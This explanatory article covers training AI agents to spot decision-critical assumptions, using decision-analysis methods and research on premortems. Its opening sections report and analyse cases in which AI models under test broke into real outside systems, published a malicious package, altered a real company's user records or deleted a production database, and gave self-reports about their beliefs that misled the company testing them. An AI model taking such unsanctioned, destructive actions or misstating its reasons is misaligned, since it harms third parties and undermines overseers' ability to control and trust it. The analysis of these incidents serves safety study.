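# Training AI agents to identify the assumptions their decisions depend on before they act

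## What an agent assumes, and when an assumption decides what it does

An AI agent is a language model that carries out tasks by taking actions, such as running code, editing files or sending messages. People rarely tell an agent everything it needs to know, so it fills the gaps with assumptions, which are things it treats as true without having been told or having checked. Most assumptions are harmless, but a few are decision-critical, meaning that a different action would be best if they were false. Research on training agents to find these few before they act is new, and it draws on decision analysis, the study of how to choose under uncertainty, and on the methods people use to examine their own plans.

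In 2026 several agents acted on false premises, with serious results. Between July and September Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, disclosed four incidents in which a model under test broke into real outside systems. Its September report, *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents*, covers three of them in depth. Each incident happened during a capture-the-flag exercise, in which the model must retrieve hidden data from a fictional company's machines. Anthropic had told the models that they were in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration error had left internet access on, and the prompts did not list which systems belonged to the exercise. In separate tests by the UK AI Security Institute, the testers had deliberately allowed internet access, and one of the same models took unsanctioned actions in nine of 43 runs, according to Anthropic's *An alignment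 assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026).

The most serious of the four involved Claude Mythos 5, which published a malicious package in a public software registry because it assumed the registry was part of the simulation. Fifteen outside systems installed the package, and the model went on to enter a security company's database. Early in the run, the model had written that publishing on the real internet would be a real-world attack, "NOT okay, and surely not the intended solution" (Anthropic, *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations*, 2026). It then dismissed the possibility that it was on the real internet. It did not recognise the authorities that issued the security certificates on its connections, and the systems' clocks showed a date in 2026, which it took as a sign of staging. The certificates and the date were both genuine.

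Most of what the model saw suggested that the system was real. Anthropic's researchers took the tool outputs from the run, showed each one in isolation to a fresh copy of Mythos 5, and asked whether it was evidence of a real or a simulated system. The fresh copies classed 79% as real. During the run, the model had clearly labelled incoming evidence as real in three cases, about 1% of its actions. In 72% it described the output as part of the simulation, and in the rest it didn't address the question. So the model was able to recognize evidence of a real system, but it interpreted the same evidence differently in the middle of a long task.

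Claude Opus 4.7 instead assumed that it had permission. After failing for most of its session to solve the exercise, it found a real company with nearly the same name as the fictional target, and it wrote in its reasoning that the site was real. Because it could reach the site from the exercise network and the names matched, it treated the company as part of the exercise and downloaded and altered user records. When the researchers replayed key moments, the model mentioned ownership or authorisation in its reasoning in only 1.5% of the re-runs. When they asked whether it had authorisation, it answered yes 75% of the time. When they then asked who had granted it, and whether it covered a real company's live system, the model conceded every time that its actions were not permitted.

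What a user tells an agent can be false, and so can the records it works from. Part of the simulation premise came from Anthropic's statement about internet access, which was wrong. But nobody had told Mythos 5 that a replica of a public registry existed. The model inferred that from the statement and never tested the inference systematically.

### Ordinary requests leave things out

An underspecified request, one that omits something needed to carry it out correctly, is enough to put an agent in this position even without a faulty test environment, and such requests are the norm. In *RealSWE*, Kim, Gwon and colleagues (2026) sorted 718 first requests that developers had sent to coding agents. In 88% of them, the developer stated the problem and gave at most a little extra context, such as a link or a date. The same was true of 7% of the tasks in two standard coding benchmarks.

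Research questions are often incomplete too. *How Specific Do I Need to Be?* (Wen, Dong et al., 2026) compared users' first and final queries in two weeks of conversations between three junior researchers and a research agent. In 176 of 203 pairs, the final query added information missing from the first, most often the scope of the question, such as the period, place or population. The study selected conversations in which the user reworded the query after seeing an answer, so the share of all queries that are incomplete is presumably lower.

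When a prompt leaves details open, the agent has to fill them in. In *AssumptionMiner*, Wu (2026) examined code that language models had written for 180 ambiguous programming prompts and counted a mean of 3.8 assumptions per task, with at least two in every task. One prompt asked for a login system that checks credentials and returns a session token. A typical solution contained at least five choices that the prompt had left open, including protecting passwords with a weak method and storing sessions only in memory. A developer would have to read the code to find them.

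An agent surfaces an assumption by stating it, or asking about it, where the user can see it before the agent acts on it. Mythos 5 repeatedly wrote its premise in its reasoning, but that did not surface the premise because nobody was reading the reasoning while it worked.

### Moving a database

Suppose that a user asks an agent to move a customer database to a new server tonight and delete the old copy. The agent has access to both servers and starts work. Among the things it may take for granted are these:

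- The old server runs version 15 of the database software, not version 16.
- The copying will take about two hours.
- Few customers will try to log in during the move.
- Every record has reached the new server intact.
- No other program still reads from the old copy.

The agent's two main options are to copy the data and delete the old copy tonight, as the user asked, or to copy the data tonight and keep the old copy until someone confirms that it is safe to delete. The last two assumptions on the list are decision-critical. If some records failed to arrive, deleting the old copy destroys them. If the billing program still has the old server's address written into it, deleting the old copy removes the data the program needs, and tomorrow's invoices fail. In either case, the agent should keep the old copy for now.

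Tom's Hardware reported a similar real case. In April 2026, a coding agent at PocketOS was doing a routine job in a staging environment, a test copy of the live system. It met an obstacle and deleted a storage volume to get past it, which also deleted the company's production database. By the founder's account, the agent afterwards wrote that it had guessed the deletion would affect only staging, and added, "I didn't verify." A model's later explanation is weak evidence of why it acted. But if anyone had known that the guess it described was false, that should have stopped the deletion.

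### Being unsure, changing the outcome, changing the best action

How unsure an agent is about an assumption is a poor guide to whether its decision depends on that assumption. The agent may have no idea which version of the software the old server runs, but if the copying tool handles both versions alike, it doesn't need to know. Kim and colleagues found something similar in real coding tasks. Adding a bug report's missing reproduction steps, or the details of the user's software environment, brought no measurable benefit, whereas adding a statement of the desired behaviour raised the success rate on bug fixes by about 8 percentage points.

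A fact can change how things turn out without changing what the agent does. If the copying takes four hours instead of two, or if more customers than usual try to log in, more people will see a maintenance page. But the agent would do the same thing either way, as long as the work still finishes before morning and no quicker method exists. *From Questions to Decisions* (Tang, Fan and colleagues, 2026) describes a candy-blending task in which the true prices of two ingredients both lower the best attainable profit, but only one of them changes which blend is best. Wu's definition of an assumption is broader. It requires an alternative choice that would also satisfy the prompt and would make the code behave differently. Many choices meet that definition without mattering to the person who asked.

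An agent can also be nearly certain of a premise on which its whole decision depends. If the copying tool has reported success, the agent has good reason to think the records are intact, but deletion is still the one step it cannot undo. How certain it needs to be depends on how bad each possible mistake would be. Anthropic's researchers interrupted a replay of a Mythos 5 run and asked the model how likely it was that the target was real. It answered 5%. When they asked why it was going ahead given that figure, it called the 5% a lazy hedge and lowered it to 1 or 2%. A 5% chance of attacking strangers is a large risk to take to win an exercise, and arguably so is a 1% chance. Across the replays in which the model admitted some possibility of real harm and then had to justify continuing, it fell back on certainty in 56% of cases and stopped or narrowed its actions in 7%.

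Whether an assumption is decision-critical also depends on the other facts and the options available. If the hosting company keeps deleted databases for thirty days, a missing record would take an hour to repair, and deleting tonight may be the best option after all.

### What moves the model and what should move the decision

An experiment can settle whether an agent's behaviour responds to a premise, which is a fact about the model. Whether the premise ought to change the decision depends on the task and the stakes, regardless of which model does the work.

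In a flip test, researchers change one premise, hold the rest fixed, and see whether the decision changes. Anthropic's researchers did something close to this with the incident transcripts. They cut off a run at a chosen step, edited the evidence in front of the model, and let it continue many times. Just before Mythos 5 committed to publishing its package, they added signs that the connection was real. The share of continuations in which the model wrote that its target might be real rose from about 11% to 88%, but the share in which it acted outside its sandbox, the sealed-off area meant for the test, stayed at about 45%. The model's use of the original route fell to 0% only when the researchers stated outright that the host was live on the public internet. Even then, it looked for a simulated way to upload the package in 22% of continuations.

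The researchers first tested Opus 4.7 by inserting a registration record showing that the company was years old. The model acted against the company's site in 67% of continuations with the record and 69% without it. The researchers had expected little change because the model already assumed the company was real. A banner stating that access was not permitted cut the rate to 23%, and in nearly all of those cases the model only read material and altered nothing. An explicit prohibition from the operator cut the rate to zero.

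These results suggest that an agent's reasoning may not show which assumptions its actions depend on. Mythos 5 brought up the simulation constantly, but only the bluntest evidence about it changed the model's actions much. Opus 4.7 almost never brought up authorisation, yet its actions changed a great deal when it was given evidence about it. Both premises should have affected the models' actions from the start.

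The Mythos 5 result also has a milder interpretation. The model wrote that the target might be real, but it may not have thought this likely, and it did abandon its route once the evidence left no room for doubt. Perhaps its behaviour did depend on whether the target was real, but it needed to be far too certain before it would stop. The effect on the targeted companies is much the same under either interpretation.

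The position of information in the transcript also mattered. A reminder of which systems were in scope stopped Mythos 5 in 90% of replays when it was the last thing the model read, but in only 40% when three of the model's own turns followed it. The reminder was equally relevant to the right decision in both positions. All these replays start partway through a run, and language models graded the outputs, so Anthropic trusts the comparisons between conditions more than any single rate.

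Anthropic changed its account of the incidents on this point. In July it described them as "closer to a harness and operational failure than a model alignment failure", on the grounds that the models had believed the real systems were simulated. (The harness is the software that runs the model.) In September it conceded that it should not have made such strong claims about belief based on what the models said they believed. A model's statement of what its decision depended on is also a self-report, and in this case self-reports had misled the company that trained the models.

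Newer models did better in simulated re-creations of the exercise. Mythos 5 took at least one severely harmful action in 82% of 150 runs, compared with 31% for Claude Opus 5 and 33% for Claude Mythos 5.1. The two newer models took such actions only in runs where they had written that the environment was a simulation. They were right, so it is hard to tell what they would do if they mistook a real environment for a simulation.

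### Check, ask, state or proceed

An agent that has noticed an assumption can check it. Before deleting the old database, it can compare the records on the two servers and search the old server's connection log for programs other than the website. But the agent can misread the result of a check. In another of the four incidents, an internal research model used roughly 50,000 tokens (the word fragments that models read and write) deliberating and testing whether the internet it had reached was real, and concluded that it was inside a sealed replica. A separate copy of the model, assessing each piece of the same evidence, classed 66% of it as pointing to the real internet, compared with 31% in the original run.

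The agent can also ask whether anything apart from the website still uses the old server. Someone has to be available to answer, and no person took part in the incident runs after the exercise began. Anthropic's researchers replayed the research model's run with a command for ending the task, which carried no penalty if the model gave a valid reason. The model used the command every time, within four turns of finding that its original target had gone down. Training can also discourage questions. The released version of Mythos 5 was trained with a penalty for unnecessary clarifying questions, though Anthropic does not single out that penalty as a cause of the incident.

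Stating the assumption takes less of the user's time. The agent might write that it will delete the old copy at midnight, assuming only the website uses it, and the user can object or say nothing. In Wu's system, the model lists its assumptions alongside its code, and the developer can revise any of them and have the affected lines rewritten.

The agent can also proceed without telling the user what it assumed, which would be reasonable for the version number of the database software. Agents often do this when more important information is missing too. Wen and colleagues found that research agents struggled to recognise when a query lacked critical information, and even when they did, they often went ahead without asking the user.

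## Calculating how much a decision depends on an assumption

Decision analysis has several methods for testing whether an assumption is decision-critical, which differ mainly in how much information the analyst must provide. The database move is simple enough that we can apply each method by hand once we assign numbers to its outcomes.

Suppose completing the move as the user asked, by deleting the old copy tonight, is worth 100 if nothing breaks and −900 if another program still reads from that copy. Keeping the copy for a week is worth 80 either way, because the user pays for a second server and has to come back to finish the job.

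| | No other program reads the old copy | Another program reads it |
|---|---|---|
| Delete tonight | 100 | −900 |
| Keep the copy for a week | 80 | 80 |

### Flipping one premise

An analyst can run a flip test on the task itself as well as on a model. If nothing else reads the old copy, deleting it is worth 100 and keeping it is worth 80, so deleting is better. If something else does read it, deleting is worth −900 and keeping is still worth 80. The better option changes, so the assumption is decision-critical. If copying takes four hours instead of two in the first case, and this lowers the value of both options by 10, deleting is still better, by 90 to 70.

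The test requires only a list of options, an alternative to the premise, and a judgement of which option is best in each case. Because it doesn't consider how likely the alternative is, it flags far too many premises. For example, the user would want the old copy if the new data centre burned down tonight, so the test flags the premise that it won't, and an agent that held back over every such premise would never delete anything.

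To sort the likely dangers from the remote ones, the analyst has to bring in a probability. Let *p* be the chance that another program reads the old copy. The expected value of deleting tonight, which is the average of its outcomes weighted by their chances, is

100(1 − *p*) − 900*p* = 100 − 1000*p*

Keeping the copy is worth 80 whatever *p* is, so the two options are equal when *p* is 0.02. The agent should delete the copy if the chance of a reader is below 2% and keep it if the chance is higher, so it only needs to know whether the chance is above or below that threshold, not its exact value.

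British officials have to work out the same kind of threshold before they spend public money. HM Treasury's *The Green Book* (2026), the government's guide to appraising proposals, defines a switching value as the value a key variable would have to reach before an option stopped being good value for money. It suggests also asking at what value another shortlisted option would overtake it. HM Treasury's *Examples of appraisal calculations* (2026) describes a project with a net benefit of £582,000 on its central estimates. If equipment costs run 40% above forecast every year, the net benefit falls to £432,000 and the project is still worth doing. The net benefit would reach zero if the initial investment rose from the planned £2 million to £2,582,000, a 29% overrun that is plausible for a public project. On the same figures, equipment costs would have to run about 155% above forecast every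 year to have the same effect.

### The tornado diagram

Most decisions rest on more than one uncertain quantity. In one-at-a-time sensitivity analysis, the analyst works down a list of them and records how far each one moves the result. McNamee and Celona (2008), in *Decision Analysis for the Professional*, give the usual procedure:

1. Set every quantity to a base value, ideally one that people think is as likely to prove too high as too low, and calculate the result.
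2. Give each quantity a low value, with a 10% chance that the truth is lower, and a high value, with a 10% chance that the truth is higher.
3. Move one quantity to its low value and then to its high value, with the rest at their base values, and note the swing in the result.
4. Draw each swing as a horizontal bar, with the longest at the top.

Analysts call the chart a tornado diagram because its bars narrow towards the bottom. Drawing one requires a model that calculates the result from the assumptions, and a range for each assumption. In the textbook's main example, a medical diagnostics company has 19 uncertain inputs to its forecast for a new product. McNamee and Celona compare them by squaring each input's swing and dividing that square by the sum of all the squares. By that measure, two inputs, the product's peak market share and whether it works, account for 87% of the uncertainty.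 In their experience, the top three or four inputs usually account for 80 to 90%.

A tornado diagram for the database move would mislead in two ways, however. First, the length of a bar shows how much an assumption changes an option's result, even if it doesn't change which option is better. The duration of the copying gets a bar of length 10 in the diagrams for both deleting and keeping. McNamee and Celona warn that the largest uncertainties often push every option up or down by about the same amount, and they advise merging these to leave room for the ones that affect the options differently. Here it is simpler to draw the diagram for the difference between the two options, which is 20 however long the copying takes, so that bar disappears.

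The 10% convention causes the other problem. If there is a 5% chance that another program reads the old copy, then the low and high values are both "no reader", and the assumption that matters most gets no bar. To avoid this, an analyst has to set a yes-or-no assumption to each value in turn. McNamee and Celona do this for whether the new product works, and they note that it distorts the percentages.

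### What it is worth to find out

Value of information puts the options, the probabilities and the stakes into one figure. The expected value of perfect information is how much better the decision would turn out, on average, if the agent learned the truth before acting. Howard Raiffa and Robert Schlaifer, in *Applied Statistical Decision Theory* (1961, reissued in 2000), developed techniques for applying utility and subjective probability to sampling problems, where someone can gather data before choosing. Ronald Howard, one of the founders of decision analysis, set out a general theory of information value in 1966. The formula is

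EVPI = E[maxₐ *u*(*a*, *s*)] − maxₐ E[*u*(*a*, *s*)]

where *u*(*a*, *s*) is the worth of action *a* when the facts are *s*, and E is the average over the possible facts, weighted by their chances. In the term before the minus sign, the agent learns the facts and then picks the best action for them. In the term after it, the agent has to pick one action to cover every case.

If there is a 1% chance that the copy has a reader, an agent that cannot check should delete it, for an expected value of 90. An agent that can check will delete the copy 99 times in 100, for 100 each time, and keep it once, for 80. That averages 99.8, so the information is worth 9.8. At a 5% chance, the agent that cannot check should keep the copy, for 80. Checking would raise the average to 99, so the information is worth 19.

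McNamee and Celona calculate such figures with a shorter method that shows more clearly where the value comes from. They count only the answers that would change the choice, so if no answer would change it, the information has no value. When the chance of a reader is 1%, the agent will delete the copy unless it learns that there is a reader. That answer improves the result by 980 and comes up 1% of the time, so the information is worth 9.8. When the chance is 5%, the agent will keep the copy unless it learns that there is no reader. That answer improves the result by only 20 but comes up 95% of the time, so the information is worth 19.

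In one example, a company is deciding what to bid for a contract. Its best bid is $500,000, for an expected profit of $65,000. Knowing a rival's bid would change the company's own bid only if the rival bid $800,000. The company would then raise its bid to $700,000 and gain $200,000. The chance of this is 15%, so knowing the rival's bid is worth $30,000. Knowing its own costs in advance is worth $20,000. The company has no ethical way to learn the rival's bid, but it can learn about its costs by building a prototype. Its president approves a prototype on condition that it costs well under $20,000.

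The condition is "well under" because a prototype gives imperfect information, and no real check is worth more than perfect information. Suppose the agent can search the old server's connection log, which has a 90% chance of showing a reader if there is one and never shows one that isn't there. If the chance of a reader is 5%, the agent would keep the copy if the log showed one and delete it otherwise. That plan has an expected value of 94.1, so the search is worth 14.1, compared with 19 for perfect information.

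### Why reducing uncertainty is the wrong target

An agent may be least sure about something that has no effect on its decision, so it should not choose what to look into by uncertainty alone. Entropy measures uncertainty in bits. A fair coin toss has one bit, and a yes-or-no question whose answer is yes with probability *p* has −*p* log₂ *p* − (1 − *p*) log₂(1 − *p*) bits. Suppose the copying is equally likely to take two hours or four and, as before, the longer time lowers both options by 10. The table compares the question of how long the copying takes with the question of whether another program reads the old copy.

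| Unknown | Uncertainty in bits | Best action without finding out | Value of finding out |
|---|---|---|---|
| A reader, 1% chance | 0.08 | Delete | 9.8 |
| A reader, 2% chance | 0.14 | Either | 19.6 |
| A reader, 5% chance | 0.29 | Keep | 19 |
| A reader, 50% chance | 1.00 | Keep | 10 |
| Slow copying, 50% chance | 1.00 | The same either way | 0 |

If the chance of a reader is 1%, the agent has about twelve times as much uncertainty, in bits, about how long the copying will take as about whether there is a reader. An agent that chose its questions by how many bits of uncertainty they removed would ask the user how long the copying will take, even though no answer would change what it does. Leonard Savage, the statistician who laid much of the groundwork for modern decision theory, called the underlying rule the sure-thing principle: someone who would take the same action whether or not an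 event occurs should take it without knowing whether the event occurs.

Even with a single assumption, uncertainty is a poor measure of how much the decision depends on it. As the chance that the copy has a reader rises from 2% to 50%, the uncertainty grows sevenfold, but the value of checking falls by half. Checking is most valuable at the switching point, where the agent has the least reason to prefer either option. At 50% the choice is easier, because no sensible agent would delete the copy.

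A valuable check can also leave an agent less certain than before. Suppose an agent is about to delete a copy because it puts the chance of a reader at 1%. It then finds a connection in the log from an address it doesn't recognise, which raises the chance to 50%. Its uncertainty has risen from 0.08 bits to 1 bit. But deleting now has an expected value of −400, while keeping the copy is worth 80, so the agent gains 480 in expected value by switching to keeping it.

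### Choosing without probabilities

Sometimes nobody can put a defensible number on the chance of a reader. The minimax regret rule does without one. *Coping with Inductive Risk When Theories are Underdetermined* (2026) gives the standard definition of the regret of an action *c* when the facts are *s*:

regret(*c*, *s*) = max_d *w*(*d*, *s*) − *w*(*c*, *s*)

Here *w* is the worth of an action, and the maximum is over all available actions *d*. The rule is to choose the action whose largest regret is smallest. If nothing else reads the old copy, deleting it has no regret and keeping it has a regret of 20. If something does read it, keeping it has no regret and deleting it has a regret of 980. The rule is therefore to keep the copy, because the largest regret is 20 for keeping it and 980 for deleting it.

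The expected value of perfect information equals the expected regret of the best action available without it. When the chance of a reader is 1%, that action is to delete. Deleting has a regret of 980 only if there is a reader, so the expected value of perfect information is 1% of 980, or 9.8.

Savage discussed minimax regret in a 1951 paper and compared it with an older rule, maximin, which is to pick the action whose worst outcome is least bad. The agent should also keep the copy under maximin, since 80 is better than −900, but the two rules can lead to different choices. Suppose the hosting company can restore a deleted database within an hour, so that deleting is worth 70 if there is a reader. Under maximin the agent should still keep the copy, because 80 is better than 70. Under minimax regret it should delete the copy, because its largest possible regret is then 10, compared with 20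 for keeping it.

Savage thought maximin "ultra-pessimistic" and complained, in a passage quoted in session notes from cemmap, a London centre for econometrics, that it can lead people to ignore any amount of evidence. The original database example shows how. Suppose the log misses a fraction *m* of readers, and the agent can either always keep the copy or follow the log, deleting the copy whenever the log shows no readers. If there is a reader, following the log is worth 80 − 980*m* on average and always keeping the copy is worth 80, so a maximin agent will ignore the log unless it is perfect. Under minimax regret, the agent should follow the log once 980*m* is below 20, which means the log misses fewer than about 2% of readers.

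Minimax regret has an awkward property of its own, which Herman Chernoff pointed out in 1954. Adding an option that nobody chooses can change which of the others comes out best. In the case where the hosting company can restore the data, the rule favours deleting. A third option would be to call off the move and spend the night tracking down every program that uses the old server. This is worth 95 if there is such a program and 0 if there isn't. Its maximum regret is 100, so the rule never selects it. But if there is such a program, the best attainable result is now 95 instead of 80, which raises the maximum regret of deleting from 10 to 25. The maximum regret of keeping stays at 20, so the rule now favours keeping.

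*Minimax decision rules for planning under uncertainty* (2022) finds such reversals to be very widespread when planners use regret. It also reviews a defence of the rule from first principles by the economist Jörg Stoye, who gave eight axioms that together imply minimax regret but weaken the condition that Chernoff wanted to keep. *Econometrics For Decision Making* (2019) dismisses the objection for a different reason. When the rule picks out a single action, no other action is at least as good in every case and better in some, so the reversals never lead to a plainly inferior choice. That is a fair reply about the quality of the choice, but it is less reassuring for an AI agent, which usually draws up its own list of options. Two agents with the same facts and values could disagree about deleting the old copy because one of them had thought of an extra plan that neither would follow.

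### Assumptions that matter only together

Now suppose the user has a backup of the old database. If the backup is complete, an engineer can restore any data another program loses, so deleting tonight is still worth 100. Deleting is worth −900, as before, only if another program reads the database and the backup is incomplete.

The analyst starts by assuming that there is no reader and that the backup is complete. Changing either assumption alone leaves the value of deleting at 100, so both appear harmless, and both bars in a tornado diagram have zero length. But if there is a 20% chance of a reader and an independent 20% chance that the backup is incomplete, there is a 4% chance of both. Deleting then has an expected value of 60, and the agent should keep the copy.

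*Why So Many Published Sensitivity Analyses Are False* (Saltelli, Aleksankina and colleagues, 2017) uses a cube to show how changing one assumption at a time misses combinations. Three assumptions are the dimensions of the cube, and the base case is at its centre. An analyst who changes one assumption at a time can reach the faces of the cube but never its corners. The unexplored share of the space grows quickly with the number of assumptions, and with ten it is over 99.75%. Similarly, ten yes-or-no assumptions have 1,024 combinations, and flipping one at a time from a base case covers 11 of them, including the base case.

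Changing one factor at a time is still common. Saltelli and colleagues reviewed 280 highly cited papers on sensitivity analysis and uncertainty in models and found that 34% used this method. It is adequate when the model is linear, but fewer than one in ten papers used a clearly linear model. They suggest that analysts favor the method because a model is less likely to crash when only one input changes, they trust their base case, and any change in the result has an obvious cause. *Time-dependent global sensitivity analysis of the Doyle-Fuller-Newman model* (2025), a study of a standard battery model, rejects the method because it cannot account for interactions between parameters.

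As a partial remedy, McNamee and Celona jointly vary quantities that tend to be high or low together, such as the growth in costs of a company's products. But a reader and an incomplete backup may be uncorrelated, so an analyst looking for correlations would have no reason to vary them together.

Sobol indices, named after the mathematician Ilya Sobol, are a more systematic way to find interactions. The analyst runs the model on many combinations of inputs, drawn according to their probabilities, and divides the variance of the result among them. The first-order index of an input *Xᵢ* is

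*Sᵢ* = Var(E[*Y* | *Xᵢ*]) / Var(*Y*)

which is the share of the variance in the result *Y* that would go away, on average, if someone fixed *Xᵢ*. Higher-order indices give the shares that belong to combinations. In the backup example, with both chances at 20%, the reader has a first-order index of one sixth and so does the backup. The remaining two thirds belongs to the pair.

Another way to divide the effect is to use Shapley values, which Lloyd Shapley devised in 1953 to share out a group's gains among its members. The analyst adds the changes one by one in every possible order, records how much each one changes the result, and averages over the orders. Suppose a reader and an incomplete backup together cause a loss of 1,000, but neither does any damage alone. The whole loss appears when the second change is added, and each change is second in half the orders, so each gets 500. These shares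 are easy to report because they add up to the total, but they don't show that either change alone would have been harmless. Computing them exactly also takes a lot of work, because the analyst needs a result for every combination of assumptions, and 20 yes-or-no assumptions have more than a million combinations.

Like a long bar in a tornado diagram, a large variance doesn't show that the decision could change. In the simpler example, the Sobol indices for the value of keeping the copy are 1 for the duration of the copying and 0 for the reader. The indices are relevant to the choice only if *Y* is the difference in value between the options, and even then *Y* may vary widely without changing sign.

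Value of information works better than flipping for the backup example because it averages over the assumptions that stay unknown. With both chances at 20%, learning whether there is a reader is worth 16, learning whether the backup is complete is also worth 16, and learning both is worth 19.2. Learning both is worth less than the sum of the separate values, 32, because once either answer is known, the other adds only 3.2. In the bidding example, McNamee and Celona calculate a joint value slightly larger than the sum of the separate values, $51,300 against $50,000.

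The method can still miss a pair of assumptions that matter only together if the agent values each question separately. Suppose there is a 1% chance that there is a reader and a 1% chance that the backup is incomplete. If the agent learned only that there was a reader, it would still delete, because the backup would almost certainly be complete. Learning the answer to either question alone is therefore worth nothing, but learning both is worth 0.098. That is very little at these stakes, but the value would be large if the potential loss were a hospital's records.

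### What the calculation needs

McNamee and Celona list three things anyone needs to make a decision: alternatives, information about them, and values to judge them by. An agent can get each of these wrong. Alternatives matter because information is useless to an agent that cannot act on it. For example, if the lease on the old server ends tonight and the copy will be lost at midnight whatever the agent does, knowing about the reader is worth nothing unless the agent can arrange something else.

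HM Treasury calls estimating probabilities "often challenging and subjective", and an agent's estimates may be worse than an official's. In the database example, lowering the estimate from 5% to 1%, much as Mythos 5 did under questioning, would change the decision from keeping the copy to deleting it. Saltelli and colleagues describe a related temptation among human modellers to narrow the ranges of their inputs until they get the result they want. McNamee and Celona advise working out how far a probability could move before the choice changed. If everyone's estimate falls on the same side of that point, they don't need to agree on the probability to make the choice.

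The switching point depends heavily on the values, which are the user's to set. If deleting were worth −90 instead of −900, the agent could accept a chance of up to about 10.5%. If it were worth −9,900, the agent could accept only 0.2%. If the user has never told the agent what an hour of failed billing costs, the agent lacks the number it needs to calculate the switching point.

The list of assumptions is the hardest input to supply, and none of these methods can rank an assumption that nobody has listed. If nobody thinks of the billing program, the payoff table has a single column, in which deleting is worth 100 and keeping is worth 80. Deleting then has no regret, and no question is worth asking. The arithmetic is correct, but the agent can't tell from it that a column is missing.

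## How people look for the assumptions their plans rest on

Project managers, army planners, intelligence analysts and forecasters have all developed procedures for finding assumptions that a planner has overlooked or no longer notices. The premortem is mainly a way to generate candidate assumptions. Assumption-Based Planning and the key assumptions check also do this, and then separate the important assumptions from the rest. Double crux and conditional trees are for finding the few questions whose answers would change somebody's mind.

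### Imagining that the plan has failed

In a premortem, a team supposes that its plan has already failed and tries to explain why. Klein (2007), in *Performing a Project Premortem*, gives these steps:

1. The team hears a briefing on the plan.
2. The leader announces that the project has failed spectacularly.
3. For a few minutes, each person writes down every reason they can think of for the failure, working alone and including things they would normally be too polite to mention.
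4. Starting with the project manager, each person reads out one reason that nobody has given yet, and they go round until they have recorded them all.
5. After the session, the project manager goes through the list looking for ways to strengthen the plan.

Here people ask what did go wrong, rather than what might go wrong, as they would in an ordinary critique. For the database move, the leader might say that it is tomorrow afternoon and the move has been a disaster. If somebody writes that the invoices never went out, the team has to ask where the billing program gets its data. The team has then identified a possible problem, but it still has to judge how likely the problem is and whether to change the plan.

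Klein's examples suggest that a premortem works partly by getting people to say what they already know. One team was preparing algorithms for military planners. In its premortem, a member who had been silent throughout a long kickoff meeting pointed out that one algorithm wouldn't easily fit on some of the laptops in the field, so the software would take hours to run when users needed quick results. The developers already had a shortcut, which they had been reluctant to mention. In another organisation's premortem, a senior executive suggested that the imagined failure happened because the team had too little time to prepare a business case before a corporate review. Nobody had mentioned time constraints in the 90-minute kickoff meeting.

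In both cases, somebody in the room knew the fact missing from the plan. A premortem makes criticizing the plan the assigned task, so that person no longer has to volunteer the criticism. It is less clear how much the exercise helps when nobody present knows the missing fact, for example if the only engineer who knew about the billing program left last year.

### What the premortem experiments measured

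Klein wrote that people become 30% better at correctly identifying the reasons for an outcome when they imagine that it has already happened, and advocates of premortems often repeat this claim. The figure comes from a 1989 study by Deborah Mitchell, Jay Russo and Nancy Pennington. As *The premortem*, an online review of the research, points out, people in the study who imagined that an event had certainly happened gave about 30% more reasons for it than people who considered that it might happen. The study did not assess the quality of the reasons, so it doesn't show that anyone identified them more correctly.

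Later experiments mostly measured confidence in a plan. Veinott, Klein and Wiggins (2010), in *Evaluating the effectiveness of the PreMortem technique on plan confidence*, had 178 university students assess a plan for a lockdown during an H1N1 flu outbreak, under five conditions. According to *The premortem*, imagining that the plan had failed lowered confidence about twice as much as listing pros and cons or listing only cons. When the students then proposed solutions, confidence recovered most in the premortem group. The researchers attributed the technique's effect to treating the failure as certain and focusing on reasons for it.

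A fall in confidence is an improvement only if people were too confident to begin with. A vivid story about an unlikely event could also lower their confidence. If confidence rises after people propose solutions, they may have improved the plan or may merely feel better about it.

Keysor, Wojtyna and Veinott (2020), in *Premortem*, added a comparison with imagined success. They showed 53 students a university's response to a possible security breach, which gave everyone five days to change their email password. One group imagined that the plan had failed completely, another imagined that it had succeeded completely, and a control group did an unrelated task. All three groups rated their confidence from 0 to 100 before and after. Confidence fell more in the premortem group than in the other two, a large effect by the usual conventions (*d* = 0.81). A second experiment with 43 students found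 no significant difference between doing a premortem alone and doing it in a group, although a study that small could easily miss a moderate difference. The researchers concluded that the small change in procedure had "led to better idea generation", but they reported only ratings of confidence and understanding, and left analysis of the reasons and solutions to future studies.

A related finding has failed to replicate. In 2004 Lawrence Sanna and Norbert Schwarz reported that students who first listed reasons they might do poorly became less overconfident about an exam and less prone to underestimate how long things would take. *Reducing the Overconfidence Effect and Planning Fallacy* (Munnich, Ortega and colleagues, 2018) found neither effect. This is a reason to be careful with small studies of confidence, but it did not test the premortem itself, because the students considered how they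 might do badly rather than supposing that they already had.

*How to Catch a Black Swan* (2016), by Gallop, Willy and Bischoff, is the experiment that comes closest to testing whether people find the right assumption. *The premortem* describes its design. The researchers randomly assigned 101 experienced programme managers and engineers to teams of four to six, and trained each team in either brainstorming or the premortem. Each team had 45 minutes to find the risks in a plan to add a proximity fuse to a torpedo that had used only a contact fuse, and to recommend changes. A panel of senior faculty then scored each risk for creativity and plausibility. The scenario came from a real project, so the panel could also check which teams had named the hard-to-predict risks that the real planners had missed.

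The premortem teams found significantly more risks that scored highly on both scales, proposed more effective changes, and were better at naming the risks from the historical case. This is much better evidence than a count of reasons, because the researchers could compare the lists with a known answer. However, the study used only one scenario, and its 101 participants formed at most 25 teams. Requiring risks to be creative also counts against obvious ones, and an obvious risk may be the one that should change the plan. The teams also didn't have to say which risk mattered most, so a team could do well by listing the right risk among many others.

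Reports from working teams suggest that it is easy to produce a long list of risks. EFCOG, an association of contractors that run US Department of Energy sites, reviewed 39 premortems from almost eight years at the Savannah River nuclear site and concluded that they had greatly improved project teams' ability to identify risks. *Premortems in Game Development Teams* (Roose, Lehman and Veinott, 2023) followed ten teams (68 people) through a year-long project. The teams came up with an average of 17.8 distinct reasons for failure and 16.7 ways to deal with them. Many of the reasons concerned games that were too complex, with too many levels or branching paths, but surprisingly few teams revised their plans to make the game simpler. The teams had apparently identified an important assumption, that they could build everything they had designed, and kept relying on it.

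### Working from the written plan

Assumption-Based Planning begins with an existing plan instead of an imagined failure. James Dewar and others at RAND, a US research institute, developed it for army planners who were looking as much as 30 years ahead and could no longer rely on extending current trends. Dewar, in *Assumption-Based Planning*, a later book on the method, illustrates the five steps with a plan for a romantic dinner on a restaurant patio:

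1. List the plan's assumptions. Both people are free on Friday, the restaurant has a table outside, the weather is good, and the car works.
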